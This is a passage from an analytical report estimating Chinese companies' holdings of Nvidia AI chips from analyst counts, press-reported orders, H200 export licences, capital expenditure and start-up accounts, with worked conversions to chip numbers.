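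Nvidia's revenue nevertheless supports the higher figure. Caijing had no spending data for ByteDance, one of the two largest Chinese buyers in Omdia's table, and it published its estimate in November, before the year ended. Both facts would make its total too low.

Neither total includes a separate figure for Alibaba or Baidu. Confino describes ByteDance and Tencent as Nvidia's largest customers after Microsoft, which implies that Alibaba bought fewer than about 230,000 Hopper chips in 2024. A tighter limit is hard to find because the other published figures leave room for several explanations. According to a report by The Register, reproduced as *Some stats on AMD vs NVDA AI processors*, Omdia credited Nvidia's 12 largest customers with more than two million Hopper chips, while the published 2024 figures add up to 1.86 million. CoreWeave, which has no figure in the table, could account for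 the whole difference, since it added about 197,000 GPUs that year according to Epoch's reading of its filing.

No comparable customer table for 2025 or 2026 appears to be public. Epoch AI found no newer analyst estimates, so it extended the 2024 shares into 2025 even for American companies. A paid Omdia report from July 2025 covers Nvidia stockpiles at several Asian cloud companies, including all four Chinese hyperscalers. Its public announcement, *China Hyperscalers Commercialize AI Amid Export Restrictions but Modern GPUs Remain Limited* (2025), describes heavy stockpiling of H800s and H20s in 2024 and early 2025 but gives no totals.

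### TrendForce's shares of AI servers

TrendForce's older estimates give each buyer's share of worldwide server shipments instead of chip counts. TrendForce estimated that ByteDance made 6.2% of AI server purchases in 2022, Tencent 2.3%, and Alibaba and Baidu 1.5% each, for a total of 11.5%. Kung (2023) estimated in *NVIDIA Experiences Strong Cloud AI Demand but Faces Challenges in China* that the four companies' combined share of high-end AI servers was about 6.3% in 2023, and forecast that it would fall below 4% in 2024.

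The companies' share fell from 11.5% to 6.3%, but they may not have bought fewer chips. The world market was growing very quickly, so a company could buy more servers and still lose share. The later figure also covers only high-end servers.

ByteDance was by far the largest Chinese buyer in TrendForce's 2022 figures but well behind Tencent in Omdia's 2023 table. One possible reason is that Omdia's table excludes the A800, which ByteDance could have bought in large numbers in 2023.

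The estimates conflict most for 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold about 2.7 million Hopper chips that year. ByteDance and Tencent's combined 460,000 would be 17% of that total, or 12% if the total excludes H20s and they are added to it. Either share is at least three times the share TrendForce forecast for four companies.

Definitions account for part of this gap. Kung's high-end category includes servers with AMD chips and with custom chips such as Google's, which raises the world total and lowers the Chinese share. TrendForce may also not have classed H20 servers as high-end. Kung wrote in November 2023, when Chinese cloud companies were still testing the H20 and nobody could know how many they would buy. The forecast records what analysts expected after the October 2023 restrictions, but it is poor evidence of what the companies bought.

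### IDC's count of cards in China

IDC's figures are more recent and much harder to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Reuters saw an IDC report according to which suppliers shipped about 4 million AI accelerator cards in China in 2025. Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026), which carries the Reuters story, gives this breakdown:

| Supplier | Cards shipped in China in 2025 | Share |
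|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | About 2.2 million | 55% |
| Chinese companies | 1.65 million | 41% |
| AMD | About 160,000 | 4% |

Nvidia's figure of 2.2 million covers one year, while Epoch's estimate of 1.93 million official chips covers sales over several years, so the two disagree by much more than the difference between their totals.

IDC's next count found that Nvidia shipped 678,000 accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, 44% fewer than a year earlier, according to China Money Network's *Huawei Gains Ground in China’s AI Chip Market, Nvidia’s Share Falls* (2026). Nvidia therefore shipped about 1.21 million in the first half of 2025 (678,000 ÷ 0.56), which leaves about 0.99 million of that year's total for the second half.

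For comparison, Nvidia's official H20 sales were about 404,000 from February to April 2025. Adding about 90,000 for January, the previous year's monthly average, brings the total for the first half of 2025 to roughly half a million. After that, Nvidia sold only about 5,000 H20s under licence, and no H200s arrived until August 2026.

| Period | Nvidia cards counted by IDC | Official H20 and H200 sales | Difference |
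|---|---|---|---|
| January to June 2025 | 1.21 million | About 0.50 million | 0.71 million |
| July to December 2025 | 0.99 million | About 0.005 million | 0.98 million |
| January to June 2026 | 0.68 million | Almost none | 0.68 million |
| Total | 2.88 million | About 0.5 million | About 2.4 million |

Official sales of Nvidia's main AI chips almost stopped between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, but IDC's count of cards fell by only 44%. Most of the cards IDC counted must therefore have been other kinds of card, or have reached China outside official sales or at another time.

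#### Late deliveries

Some cards that Nvidia sold in 2024 may have gone into Chinese servers, and therefore into IDC's count, only in 2025. The stockpiling that Omdia described makes some delay likely. But Nvidia sold only about 1.5 million H20s in total, so even if IDC counted all of them after the start of 2025, almost 1.4 million of its 2.88 million cards would remain unexplained.

#### Weaker cards

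IDC may count many products besides the flagship chips that Epoch AI includes. In its worldwide server statistics, IDC (2025) uses the much broader category of servers with an embedded GPU. A count of all the Nvidia cards in such servers would include the L20 and L2, two weaker data-centre cards that Nvidia designed for China alongside the H20. It could also include workstation and gaming cards that buyers installed in servers.

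Broad definitions can make a count several times higher. TechInsights, another research firm, estimated that Nvidia shipped 3.76 million data-centre GPUs worldwide in 2023, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Data Center GPUs Shipments Reached Almost 4 Million in 2023*. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold just over 1 million GPUs that year.

IDC's market forecast also suggests that its count includes many cheap cards. In February 2025, 谷 reported that IDC and Inspur expected China's AI computing market to reach $25.9 billion that year. Divided among 4 million cards, that is about $6,500 per card, a little more than half of Epoch's price for an H20. This is only a rough guide, because actual spending may have exceeded the forecast and IDC may define the market differently in its two reports.

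However, weaker data-centre cards can't easily explain the later periods. Nvidia described its data-centre chip sales to China as essentially nil in autumn 2025, which seems to rule out large official sales of the L20 and L2. Workstation cards are also a doubtful explanation, because the RTX PRO 6000D attracted little demand in China and the RTX PRO 5500 went on sale only in September 2026, after the period that IDC counted. Gaming cards are a possible explanation, but only if IDC included them in what it presents as a count of AI accelerators.

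#### Unofficial imports

Smuggled chips could explain part of the gap. Epoch estimates that 300,000 to 1.6 million H100e were smuggled in 2024 and 2025 combined. The top of that range equals 1.6 million cards if all the chips were H100s, but only about 640,000 if they were all B200s. Smuggling could therefore explain most of the 2025 gap only if the true amount was near the top of the range, most of the chips were Hoppers, and most arrived in 2025. IDC would also have to have detected these chips and recorded them as Nvidia shipments.

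Reuters could not establish whether IDC counts smuggled chips. According to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026), which relays the Reuters report, IDC did not specify which products made up Nvidia's 34% share in the first half of 2026, or whether they included the B200 and B300. US rules bar sales of both chips to China, so including them would mean that IDC counts at least some smuggled hardware.

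The most plausible explanation for IDC's numbers is a broad definition, combined with some late deliveries and smuggled chips. How much each contributed is unknown. Without a list of products, the 2.2 million cards can't be converted into computing power. They would amount to about 330,000 H100e if all were H20s and 2.2 million if all were H100s, and gaming cards would need their own conversion ratios.

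## Orders and budgets reported by the press

Press reports often give the buyer, chip and price of an order, details that are missing from Nvidia's accounts. But companies may not receive all the chips they order or budget for. Between 2023 and 2026, reporters described Chinese orders worth well over $100 billion, and Nvidia delivered a small part of them.

### Orders for China-market chips, 2023 to early 2025

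In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered about 100,000 A800s, worth $1 billion, for delivery that year. It cited several unnamed people familiar with the orders. Two people close to Nvidia told the newspaper that the four firms had also bought $4 billion of chips for delivery in 2024. ByteDance alone had reportedly ordered nearly 70,000 A800s for 2024, worth about $700 million.

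The 2023 orders in this report are consistent with Epoch AI's estimate that Nvidia sold about 121,000 A800s to all Chinese customers. Most of the 2024 orders were never filled. The Wall Street Journal reported that Nvidia had been trying to ship some of them early when the US government told it that the October 2023 ban on the A800 and H800 took effect immediately. The buyers may later have spent some of the money on H20s.

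The $4 billion would have bought 400,000 chips if spent entirely on A800s at $10,000 each, or 133,000 if spent entirely on H800s at $30,000 each, the middle of Epoch's price range. The two purchases would have provided almost the same computing power, roughly 126,000 and 133,000 H100e respectively, because an H800 cost three times as much as an A800 and was about three times as fast.

Reported orders can also understate a firm's total purchases. Omdia estimated that the four firms obtained more than 120,000 H100s and H800s in 2023, which would have cost about $3.6 billion at Epoch's central price. The $1 billion order for A800s includes none of these chips. The newspaper's sources described particular deals, and counting only those would miss most of the computing power the firms bought that year.

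The Information reported in September 2024 that ByteDance had ordered more than 200,000 H20s that year for over $2 billion. Omdia later counted about 230,000 Hopper chips for ByteDance in 2024. The two figures are close, although both may come from the same suppliers. They almost certainly include many of the same chips, so adding them together would count those chips twice. No new US rule interrupted H20 deliveries that year, so this is the reported order most likely to have reached ByteDance's data centres. It would have added about 30,000 H100 equivalents.

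Orders then grew much faster than deliveries. TweakTown's *Chinese companies including TikTok owner ByteDance, purchase $16B worth of NVIDIA H20* relays a report by The Information that ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others had ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025. At Epoch's price for that year:

$16 billion ÷ $11,400 ≈ 1.40 million H20s

The reported orders were for almost as many H20s as Nvidia has ever sold in China. Nvidia's H20 revenue for the quarter to April 2025 was $4.6 billion, or 29% of the value of those orders.

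Both figures can be right if the orders were for delivery over about two quarters. Nvidia's H20 sales for that quarter, the shipments the licence requirement blocked and the sales Nvidia expected to lose in the next quarter total $15.1 billion, close to the reported $16 billion. The comparison is inexact because Nvidia's figures cover all its Chinese customers and some of the chips it delivered in February were probably ordered in 2024. The buyers therefore probably received fewer than 400,000 of the 1.4 million H20s before the licence requirement stopped deliveries.

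### ByteDance's budgets for 2025 and 2026

The South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025 and planned to spend 100 billion yuan (about $14 billion) in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *TikTok owner ByteDance to reportedly purchase $14 billion worth of Nvidia AI*. At the same exchange rate, the 2025 figure is about $11.9 billion.

This figure is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia's official H20 sales in 2025 totalled roughly $5.8 billion: $4.6 billion from February to April, about $1.1 billion in January if sales continued at the previous year's rate, and $60 million under the August licences. ByteDance would thus have spent twice as much on Nvidia chips as all Nvidia's Chinese customers officially spent on H20s. If ByteDance bought about 21% of those H20s, the share Omdia's count implies for 2024, its official purchases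 came to only $1.2 billion.

If both reports are correct, ByteDance must have spent most of the money on something other than officially sold H20s. Most likely, it spent the money abroad. In January 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance planned to spend about $12 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it outside China. That total is nearly the same as the 85 billion yuan reported later, so the two newspapers may have been describing the same budget, which would include rented or foreign-based computing.

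Other explanations could account for part of the gap. The sum may cover complete servers, which contain processors, memory and network equipment as well as accelerators. But even if accelerators made up only two-thirds of the cost, the company would have spent $7.9 billion on them, more than all official H20 sales. ByteDance may also have made advance payments for H20s that never arrived, or bought smuggled chips from resellers.

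In December 2025 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance had set aside the same amount, 85 billion yuan, for AI processors in 2026. The two budgets could happen to be the same size, but one of the reports may have attached the number to the wrong year.

The 85 billion yuan can't be reliably converted into a number of chips because it is unclear what the money bought. It would have paid for about 1.04 million H20s, equal to 156,000 H100e, or about 440,000 chips at $27,000 each, equal to the same number of H100e if they were H200s. The figure is useful mainly as a sign of how much ByteDance was willing to spend on computing worldwide.

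The 2026 budget is easier to convert because the report names the H200. Reuters had put the chip's price in China at about $27,000:

$14 billion ÷ $27,000 ≈ 520,000 H200s

At $20,000 each, the same money would buy 700,000 chips, and at $30,000 about 467,000. An H200 counts as one H100e, so at the central price ByteDance would have bought more computing power in a year than Nvidia had officially sold to all of China since 2022. The plan needed approval from the US and Chinese governments.

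### H200 licences and deliveries

Reuters reported at the end of December 2025 that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, while Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. At $27,000 each, the orders were worth at least $54 billion. ByteDance's 520,000 would be about a quarter of the chips ordered.

An H200 can enter a fleet on the mainland only if the US government licenses the sale, the Chinese government allows the import and Nvidia has the chip to sell. The number that a firm can receive is therefore limited by the smallest of four quantities:

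possible deliveries = the lowest of (chips ordered, chips licensed, imports allowed, chips available)

The US Commerce Department had cleared about 10 Chinese firms to buy H200s by May 2026, but none had received any, according to *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne. Unnamed sources said the cleared firms included Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* also lists the online retailer JD.com. By mid-July, a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE and two other Chinese firms had also won approval to buy advanced chips.

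A count of licensed firms may include some that were approved to buy AMD chips rather than H200s. The January 2026 rule also covers AMD's MI325X, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), and the July approvals were for Nvidia and AMD chips. The Commerce Department has given Congress a list of H200 applications and their status, but the list is confidential.

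China's approval has been much harder to get. The National Development and Reform Commission, the country's economic planning agency, must approve each purchase, and it approved almost none until the summer of 2026. The Financial Times reported on 18 August that ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, citing two people familiar with the matter. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026), which carries a Reuters summary of that report, adds that a few other firms could soon receive similar batches.

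Beijing wants the two firms to keep the rest of their licensed allowance of up to 100,000 H200s each outside the mainland. Regulators have told companies they may ship the chips to Hong Kong, which has its own customs border, but Tom's Hardware reports that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. ByteDance could therefore own tens of thousands of H200s it cannot power, and a count of owned chips would include them.

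| ByteDance's H200s | Number |
|---|---|
| Affordable with the reported 2026 budget | About 520,000 |
| Allowed by its US licence | Up to 100,000 |
| Reported on the mainland by August 2026 | About 10,000 |

A statement by a US official supports the low delivery figure. Jeffrey Kessler, who is in charge of US export controls, told a congressional committee on 14 July that "very few" H200s had gone to China. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that his statement covered Hong Kong as well as the mainland.

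Nvidia's revenue provides a numerical limit. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of its $89 billion in data-centre revenue for the quarter to 26 July, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*:

$89 billion × 1% ÷ $27,000 ≈ 33,000 H200s

Nvidia therefore shipped fewer than about 33,000 chips that quarter. The 20,000 that ByteDance and Tencent reportedly received would be worth $540 million, or 0.6% of the revenue. The two figures are consistent, though they may not cover exactly the same chips, because some of the 20,000 may have arrived after the quarter ended.

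Evidence available in early December 2026 suggests that about 20,000 H200s were on the mainland, plus any that arrived after August. If five more firms each received 10,000, the total would be 70,000, less than 4% of the 2 million that Chinese companies had reportedly ordered. In August, Nvidia was reportedly holding about 500,000 H200s built largely for Chinese customers, so supply was not limiting deliveries.

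### The RTX PRO 5500 orders

With the H200 mostly unavailable to them, Chinese firms turned to a weaker chip. Reuters reported on 20 October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s at about $11,400 a card, or over $35 billion in total. The firms plan to use the cards mainly for inference, according to Stan.

Nvidia reportedly expects to fill only 5% to 10% of some orders, but it is unclear whose. According to one source in the Reuters text carried by BNN Bloomberg, *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), Nvidia gave this warning to its "partners", which could mean distributors and server makers as well as final buyers. Kwon (2026), in *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감*, refers to "some customers". Neither account links the warning to ByteDance, Alibaba or Tencent by name.

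The three firms' likely deliveries are more uncertain than the range of 150,000 to 300,000 cards, which assumes that Nvidia fills 5% to 10% of their orders. Chinese customers had ordered more than 6 million cards by then. If Nvidia fills 5% to 10% of all those orders, it will deliver 300,000 to 600,000 cards to China. If it favours its largest customers, the three firms could receive as many as all 600,000, or about 20% of what they ordered. If it favours smaller buyers, the three could receive less than 5%.

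Bloomberg reported an even lower figure two weeks later. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, Bloomberg's unnamed sources expected Nvidia to deliver only some tens of thousands of cards, or roughly 1% of the orders, over the next few months. The report put total orders at $70 billion and the price at $11,000 per card:

- Ordered: $70 billion ÷ $11,000 ≈ 6.4 million cards
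- Delivered in the first months: 6.4 million × 1% ≈ 64,000 cards

Bloomberg's 1% and Reuters's 5% to 10% don't necessarily conflict. Bloomberg's figure covers the first few months, while Reuters gave no period, so its figure may cover all of 2027. Nvidia could deliver 64,000 cards at first and several hundred thousand by the end of the year.

One of the Reuters sources said that Nvidia could make at most 3 million of the cards worldwide in 2027, which would fill about half of the October orders if every card went to China. The expected fill rate of 5% to 10% implies that Nvidia will sell most of the cards elsewhere or make far fewer than 3 million. Two of the sources expected Nvidia to reserve much of its manufacturing capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes its chips, for Rubin, Nvidia's next platform for large data centres.

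None of these cards belongs in an estimate of a 2026 fleet, because Nvidia told customers to expect only early samples before the new year.

### Why orders exceed fleets

The table compares the main reports with what is known about deliveries. For the H20 orders of early 2025 and the H200 orders, either the number of chips or the total value was calculated from the other, using the price per chip.

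| Reported order or budget | First reported by | Chips | Deliveries by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four hyperscalers, A800s for 2023, $1 billion | Financial Times | About 100,000 | Probably most |
| Four hyperscalers, chips for 2024, $4 billion | Financial Times | 133,000 to 400,000 | US ban blocked most of them |
| ByteDance, H20s in 2024, over $2 billion | The Information | Over 200,000 | Probably most |
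| ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and others, H20s in early 2025, at least $16 billion | The Information | About 1.4 million | Probably under 400,000 |
| Chinese companies, H200s for 2026, about $54 billion | Reuters | Over 2 million | About 20,000 known |
| ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent, RTX PRO 5500s, over $35 billion | Reuters | Over 3 million | Samples at most |

New US export restrictions in October 2023 and April 2025 caused the first large gaps between orders and deliveries. Buyers who expect a ban have a reason to order early and in bulk, so orders tend to be largest just before deliveries stop.

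Rationing also inflates orders. A firm that needs 100,000 cards and expects to receive 10% of its request will ask for 1 million. It can also place the same order with several distributors or server makers and cancel the rest once one delivers. If every buyer triples its request, Nvidia's order book triples, but each buyer's share of the supply stays the same.

The RTX PRO 5500 orders look like a case of this, though no published report proves it. According to 정, Chinese orders had risen to more than 10 million cards by early December, which would cost at least $114 billion at $11,400 each. That is close to the $115.8 billion that Nvidia earned from all its products worldwide in the quarter to October, according to secwatch.observer. Real demand may also have grown, since Chinese firms are short of computing power, but they are unlikely to have set aside that much for one workstation card.

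The same money can also appear in more than one report. ByteDance's $14 billion budget for H200s could instead buy about 1.2 million RTX PRO 5500 workstation cards. If the company moved part of that budget to the workstation cards when the H200s failed to arrive, adding the two orders together would count that money twice and overstate how many chips ByteDance could buy.

Buyers also change their plans when they expect the rules to change. In 2025 they largely ignored the RTX 6000D, which performs similarly to the RTX PRO 5500. They hoped Washington would allow stronger chips, according to Stan, and thought the card was too expensive for its speed, according to Kwon. Nvidia stopped making it, and its price in China has since doubled. If Washington or Beijing allowed large H200 deliveries, buyers could cancel many of their RTX PRO 5500 orders.

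Nvidia may build chips for China that never enter a Chinese fleet. Examples include the H20 stock and supplies behind its $4.5 billion charge in 2025 and the roughly 500,000 H200s it held in August 2026. An estimate based on production intended for China would include both.

### What unnamed sources can establish

Almost all these reports rely on unnamed sources, who can have direct knowledge of a deal. Careful reporters state how many sources support each claim. In the Reuters report on the RTX PRO 5500, two people gave the size and price of the three firms' orders, and three said Nvidia could not guarantee that it would fill them. The 5% to 10% figure and the production limit of 3 million each came from one person.

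What the press's sources can know depends partly on their jobs. An employee of a company buying chips may know how many it has requested but not how many Nvidia will allot to it. A distributor may know its own allocation but not its competitors'. Both can have reasons to exaggerate. A distributor can charge more if customers believe that chips are scarce, and anyone who wants Washington to loosen its export rules benefits from reports of enormous Chinese demand.

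BNN Bloomberg, Stan and Kwon all relay the same Reuters report, so their agreement on 3 million cards adds no evidence beyond it. Bloomberg's later report is more useful because its journalists cited their own sources and reached a similar order total, although some of those sources may also have spoken to Reuters.

News outlets can also change the meaning of a number when they repeat it. Tom's Hardware describes the three firms as having "spent" the $35 billion, which suggests completed purchases, but Reuters had reported orders that Nvidia might not fill. TweakTown names Baidu among the H20 buyers in one sentence and leaves it out in another. An estimator who used only such summaries could count undelivered chips as delivered, or attribute them to the wrong firm.

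Statements that someone can be held responsible for are better evidence and usually less dramatic. Kessler's testimony and Nvidia's revenue both indicated that at most a very small number of H200s had been delivered, while the press was reporting orders in the millions. For the RTX PRO 5500, Kwon found one order that the buyer had made public. On 13 October, a technology company listed in Shenzhen disclosed that it would buy 20,000 of the cards, worth about $228 million at the reported price. The company warned investors that shortages and foreign export rules could delay or reduce the delivery.

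## What Chinese companies disclose themselves

People inside a company can know how many chips it has, but few company disclosures include a count, and those that do usually describe one cluster, a group of linked chips, at one date. Listed companies report their capital expenditure and answer analysts' questions about supply. Start-ups that have gone public report some of their spending on computing. Engineers also publish papers that name the cluster on which they trained a model.

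### Capital expenditure at Tencent and Alibaba

Tencent's capital expenditure reached 81.4 billion yuan in the quarter to September 2026, more than six times the figure a year earlier, according to 东方财富网's *腾讯第三季度资本开支同比增长超500% 国产算力链迎战略机遇期* (2026). Alibaba's rose by 60% to 50.5 billion yuan in the same quarter, according to 东方财富网's *阿里巴巴：截至2026年9月30日止季度 资本支出504.77亿元* (2026).

| Capex | Tencent | Alibaba |
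|---|---|---|
| Quarter to September 2025 | 13.0 billion yuan | 31.5 billion yuan |
| Quarter to September 2026 | 81.4 billion yuan | 50.5 billion yuan |
| The same in dollars, at 6.7 yuan to the dollar | $12.1 billion | $7.5 billion |

Tencent's capex in that quarter would have paid for about 450,000 H200s at $27,000 each. The company reportedly received about 10,000 on the mainland by August, which would have cost $270 million, or about 2% of the quarter's capex. Tencent may also have bought Nvidia chips for data centres abroad, but its capex alone doesn't show how many.

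Growth in capex is just as poor a guide to the size of a company's Nvidia fleet. Tencent's capex rose sixfold in a year when Nvidia sold almost no data-centre chips to mainland China. Most of the extra money must therefore have gone to other suppliers, to sites abroad or to goods other than AI chips.

Tencent's capex covers data centres, land-use rights, offices and intellectual property as well as computing equipment. Alibaba attributed its 60% increase in capex partly to additional computing capacity, higher prices for chip components, and extra general-purpose processors (CPUs), which it expects customers to need for AI agents. Higher prices make capex grow faster than the fleet. If equipment prices rose by 30%, a 60% increase in spending would buy only 23% more equipment.

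#### When the money counts

Companies can record spending long before or after a chip is put into use. Tencent paid out 65.1 billion yuan for capital expenditure in the quarter, 16.3 billion less than its reported capex, according to 郑 (2026), *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值，已通过国内供应链增加算力*. Its chief strategy officer, James Mitchell, said prepayments had been unusually high for two quarters. He expected them to fall, and even reverse in some quarters, now that Tencent had signed long-term contracts. A prepayment may secure chips that arrive much later, so dividing that quarter's payments by a chip price would count some chips too early.

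Comparisons between companies can mix cash payments with reported capex. 王 (2026), in *外卖翻篇，阿里把钱砸向AI*, writes that Alibaba's capex was lower than Tencent's 65.1 billion yuan, which is Tencent's cash payment. Tencent spent 29% more than Alibaba by that measure, but 61% more by its reported capex.

Alibaba's capex also swings from quarter to quarter. *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿* (饶, 2026) reports 67.8 billion yuan for the quarter to June 2026 and 50.5 billion for the next, a fall of about 25%. 王 explains that most of the money buys computing equipment and that chip deliveries come in cycles, so the drop doesn't show that Alibaba has become less willing to invest.

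#### Why capex does not give an Nvidia count

Converting capex into Nvidia chips requires three shares that neither company publishes:

Nvidia chips = capex × share spent on AI servers × share of server cost that goes on accelerators × Nvidia's share of accelerator spending ÷ price per chip

Alibaba's capital expenditure was 118.2 billion yuan (about $17.6 billion) in the two quarters to September 2026. The shares below are illustrative, but each is plausible for a large cloud company with its own chips and sites abroad.

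| | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Share of capex spent on AI servers | 50% | 80% |
| Share of server cost that goes on accelerators | 60% | 75% |
| Nvidia's share of accelerator spending | 5% | 50% |
| Spending on Nvidia chips | $0.26 billion | $5.3 billion |
| Chips at $27,000 each | 9,800 | 196,000 |

The high case gives 20 times as many chips as the low case. Nvidia's share of spending accounts for a factor of ten, and the other two shares together account for a factor of two. Better information about Alibaba's buildings or servers would therefore do little to narrow this range without a figure for domestic chips.

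Capex figures can also omit chips entirely, because a firm that rents computing as a service records the cost as an operating expense.

### The growing share of domestic chips

Nvidia's share of these budgets is falling, so estimators can't apply a ratio from 2023 or 2024 to later years. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, began offering large linked servers built on its Zhenwu M890 chip in August 2026. Its next chip, the V900, should enter mass production in early 2027 with three times the M890's computing performance. According to 王, Alibaba is already training the next Qwen model on T-Head chips, whereas Chinese developers had usually trained on foreign chips and used domestic ones for inference.

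Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, told analysts in November 2026 that domestic computing was developing faster than the company had expected. He said it would supply a growing share of the computing power Alibaba uses, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Alibaba to Use More Domestic Computing Power* (2026). 饶 reports that Wu also said changes in countries' rules on computing power might lead Alibaba to cut its long-term targets for data centres and investment. The data-centre target is 20 gigawatts of capacity, which covers electricity for all equipment, so it doesn't indicate how many Nvidia chips Alibaba plans to buy.

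Tencent buys most of its accelerators from outside suppliers, and it too is turning to Chinese chips. Mitchell said that domestic chips now run inference efficiently for its smaller models and that Tencent keeps adding capacity through Chinese suppliers. Baidu has gone further with its own chips. Its chief executive, Robin Li, said in April 2025 that it had switched on a cluster of 30,000 Kunlun P800s. If the figure is quoted without the chip's name, it could easily be mistaken for a count of Nvidia chips.

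虎嗅网's *偷传数据”风波背后，智谱30亿ARR成色几何？* (2026), a commentary on Zhipu, puts ByteDance's AI capex for 2026 at more than 200 billion yuan. That is more than twice the 100 billion yuan the company reportedly planned to spend on Nvidia chips that year. Both figures could be right, because AI capex also includes buildings and other makers' chips, but ByteDance is a private company and publishes no accounts that could confirm either.

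### What executives have said about chip stocks

Executives usually describe their stock of chips by how long it will last. In November 2023, a month after the United States barred the H800, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said the company had one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China, enough to develop its Hunyuan model for at least a couple more generations. The same month, Li said Baidu's reserve would let it keep improving its chatbot, Ernie Bot, for another year or two.

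Lau's remark is consistent with Omdia's estimate that Tencent obtained 50,000 H100s and H800s in 2023, twice as many as Alibaba. But neither his remark nor Li's can be converted into a chip count, because how long a reserve lasts also depends on the size of the next models, how often the company trains one, and how many chips it needs to serve users.

Lau was less confident three years later. According to 郑, he told analysts in November 2026 that the supply of advanced computing power had shrunk for every Chinese company, whether it rented abroad or built its own. He said Tencent's next model might take longer as a result, although he expected domestic chips to be sufficient for inference. The admission is credible because it could only hurt Tencent's share price. It suggests that Tencent is short of training chips despite its record capex.

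The two executives' remarks also suggest that Tencent increasingly uses Nvidia chips for training and domestic chips for inference. If so, its chatbot could gain many users without any growth in its Nvidia fleet.

### The accounts of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, so they now have to publish accounts. Zhipu's accounts are useful mainly because they show how misleading capex can be for a start-up. Its capex fell by 84% in 2025, from 462.3 million yuan to 74.7 million, according to its *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, published under its legal name, Knowledge Atlas Technology.

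In 2024 Zhipu mostly leased equipment, and accounting rules treat such leases as capital expenditure. In 2025 it mostly bought computing as a service, which counts as an operating expense. Anyone who followed only its capital expenditure would have concluded that Zhipu had almost stopped adding chips, although it was using more computing power.

The company owned property and equipment with a book value of 655.8 million yuan, or about $94 million, at the end of 2025. If all of it were H800s at $30,000 each, the company would have about 3,100. The true number could be lower, because the total includes other server parts and any other property, or higher, because book value falls as equipment ages.

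Zhipu's debts to its suppliers show its dependence on rented chips more clearly. It owed 727.3 million yuan in computing fees at the end of 2025, up from 269.5 million a year earlier. It had also prepaid up to 116.3 million yuan for computing and other items.

#### From rental cost to chips

Zhipu's announcement doesn't give a total for computing fees. The company's cost of sales and operating expenses came to 4.50 billion yuan in 2025, including 1.36 billion for staff, so it spent at most about 3.14 billion yuan on computing. Assuming computing made up 70% of the non-staff costs, Zhipu spent about 2.2 billion yuan on it, or $314 million at 7 yuan to the dollar.

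An hourly rental price is also needed, and two other start-ups have published enough to work one out. In its 2025 paper on the M1 model, MiniMax reported a rental cost of about $535,000 for 512 H800s over three weeks, or $2.07 per chip-hour. Kai-Fu Lee, the founder of 01.AI, said in 2024 that the start-up had trained its Yi-Lightning model on 2,000 H100s in a month for $3 million, or about $2.08 per chip-hour. Both figures may reflect a conventional price of about $2 rather than actual invoices.

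If Zhipu rented similar chips at $2 an hour and paid for them around the clock, the calculation is:

- Cost per chip for a year: $2 × 8,760 hours = $17,520
- Average number of chips rented: $314 million ÷ $17,520 ≈ 17,900

Different assumptions change the result considerably:

| Hourly price | Share of the year for which Zhipu pays for each chip | Chips |
|---|---|---|
| $3 | 100% | 12,000 |
| $2 | 100% | 17,900 |
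| $2 | 70% | 25,600 |
| $1 | 100% | 35,900 |

The 70% row describes a firm that rents extra chips for busy periods and returns them afterwards. It would still average 17,900 chips but would have about 25,600 at its busiest. Even if all of Zhipu's 3.14 billion yuan in other costs had been spent on computing, its average at $2 an hour would be only about 25,600 chips.

Part of the money paid for domestic chips, so none of these results is a count of Nvidia chips. Weaker chips also rent for less. If Zhipu had spent everything on H20s at $1 an hour, it would have rented 35,900 chips, equal to about 5,400 H100e, compared with 17,900 H100e if it had rented H800s at $2.

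The result is also out of date. Zhipu's cost of sales rose from 95 million yuan in the first half of 2025 to 702 million in the first half of 2026, mainly because of computing fees, according to 李 (2026), *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%*. At $2 per chip per hour, 702 million yuan would pay for at most about 12,000 chips to serve customers, on top of those Zhipu uses for research. The company was also moving inference to domestic chips, so its Nvidia fleet may have grown much more slowly than its costs.

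#### A calculation that became a plan

On 16 September 2026, Zhipu's executives told analysts what would happen if the company invested 30 billion yuan in 100,000 "P" of computing power, according to 吕 (2026), in *智谱高管：算力瓶颈缓解，ARR指引上调至30亿美元*. The figure is hypothetical and doesn't describe chips that the company has. Zhipu would use 40% of the computing power for research and 60% for inference, which the executives said could earn 40 billion yuan a year at full capacity and full price. 虎嗅网 later described the 30 billion yuan as Zhipu's planned investment.

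One P is a petaflop, a thousand trillion operations per second. The size of the hypothetical fleet depends on which operations Zhipu meant:

- 16-bit operations: 100,000 P ÷ 0.989 P per H100 ≈ 101,000 H100s
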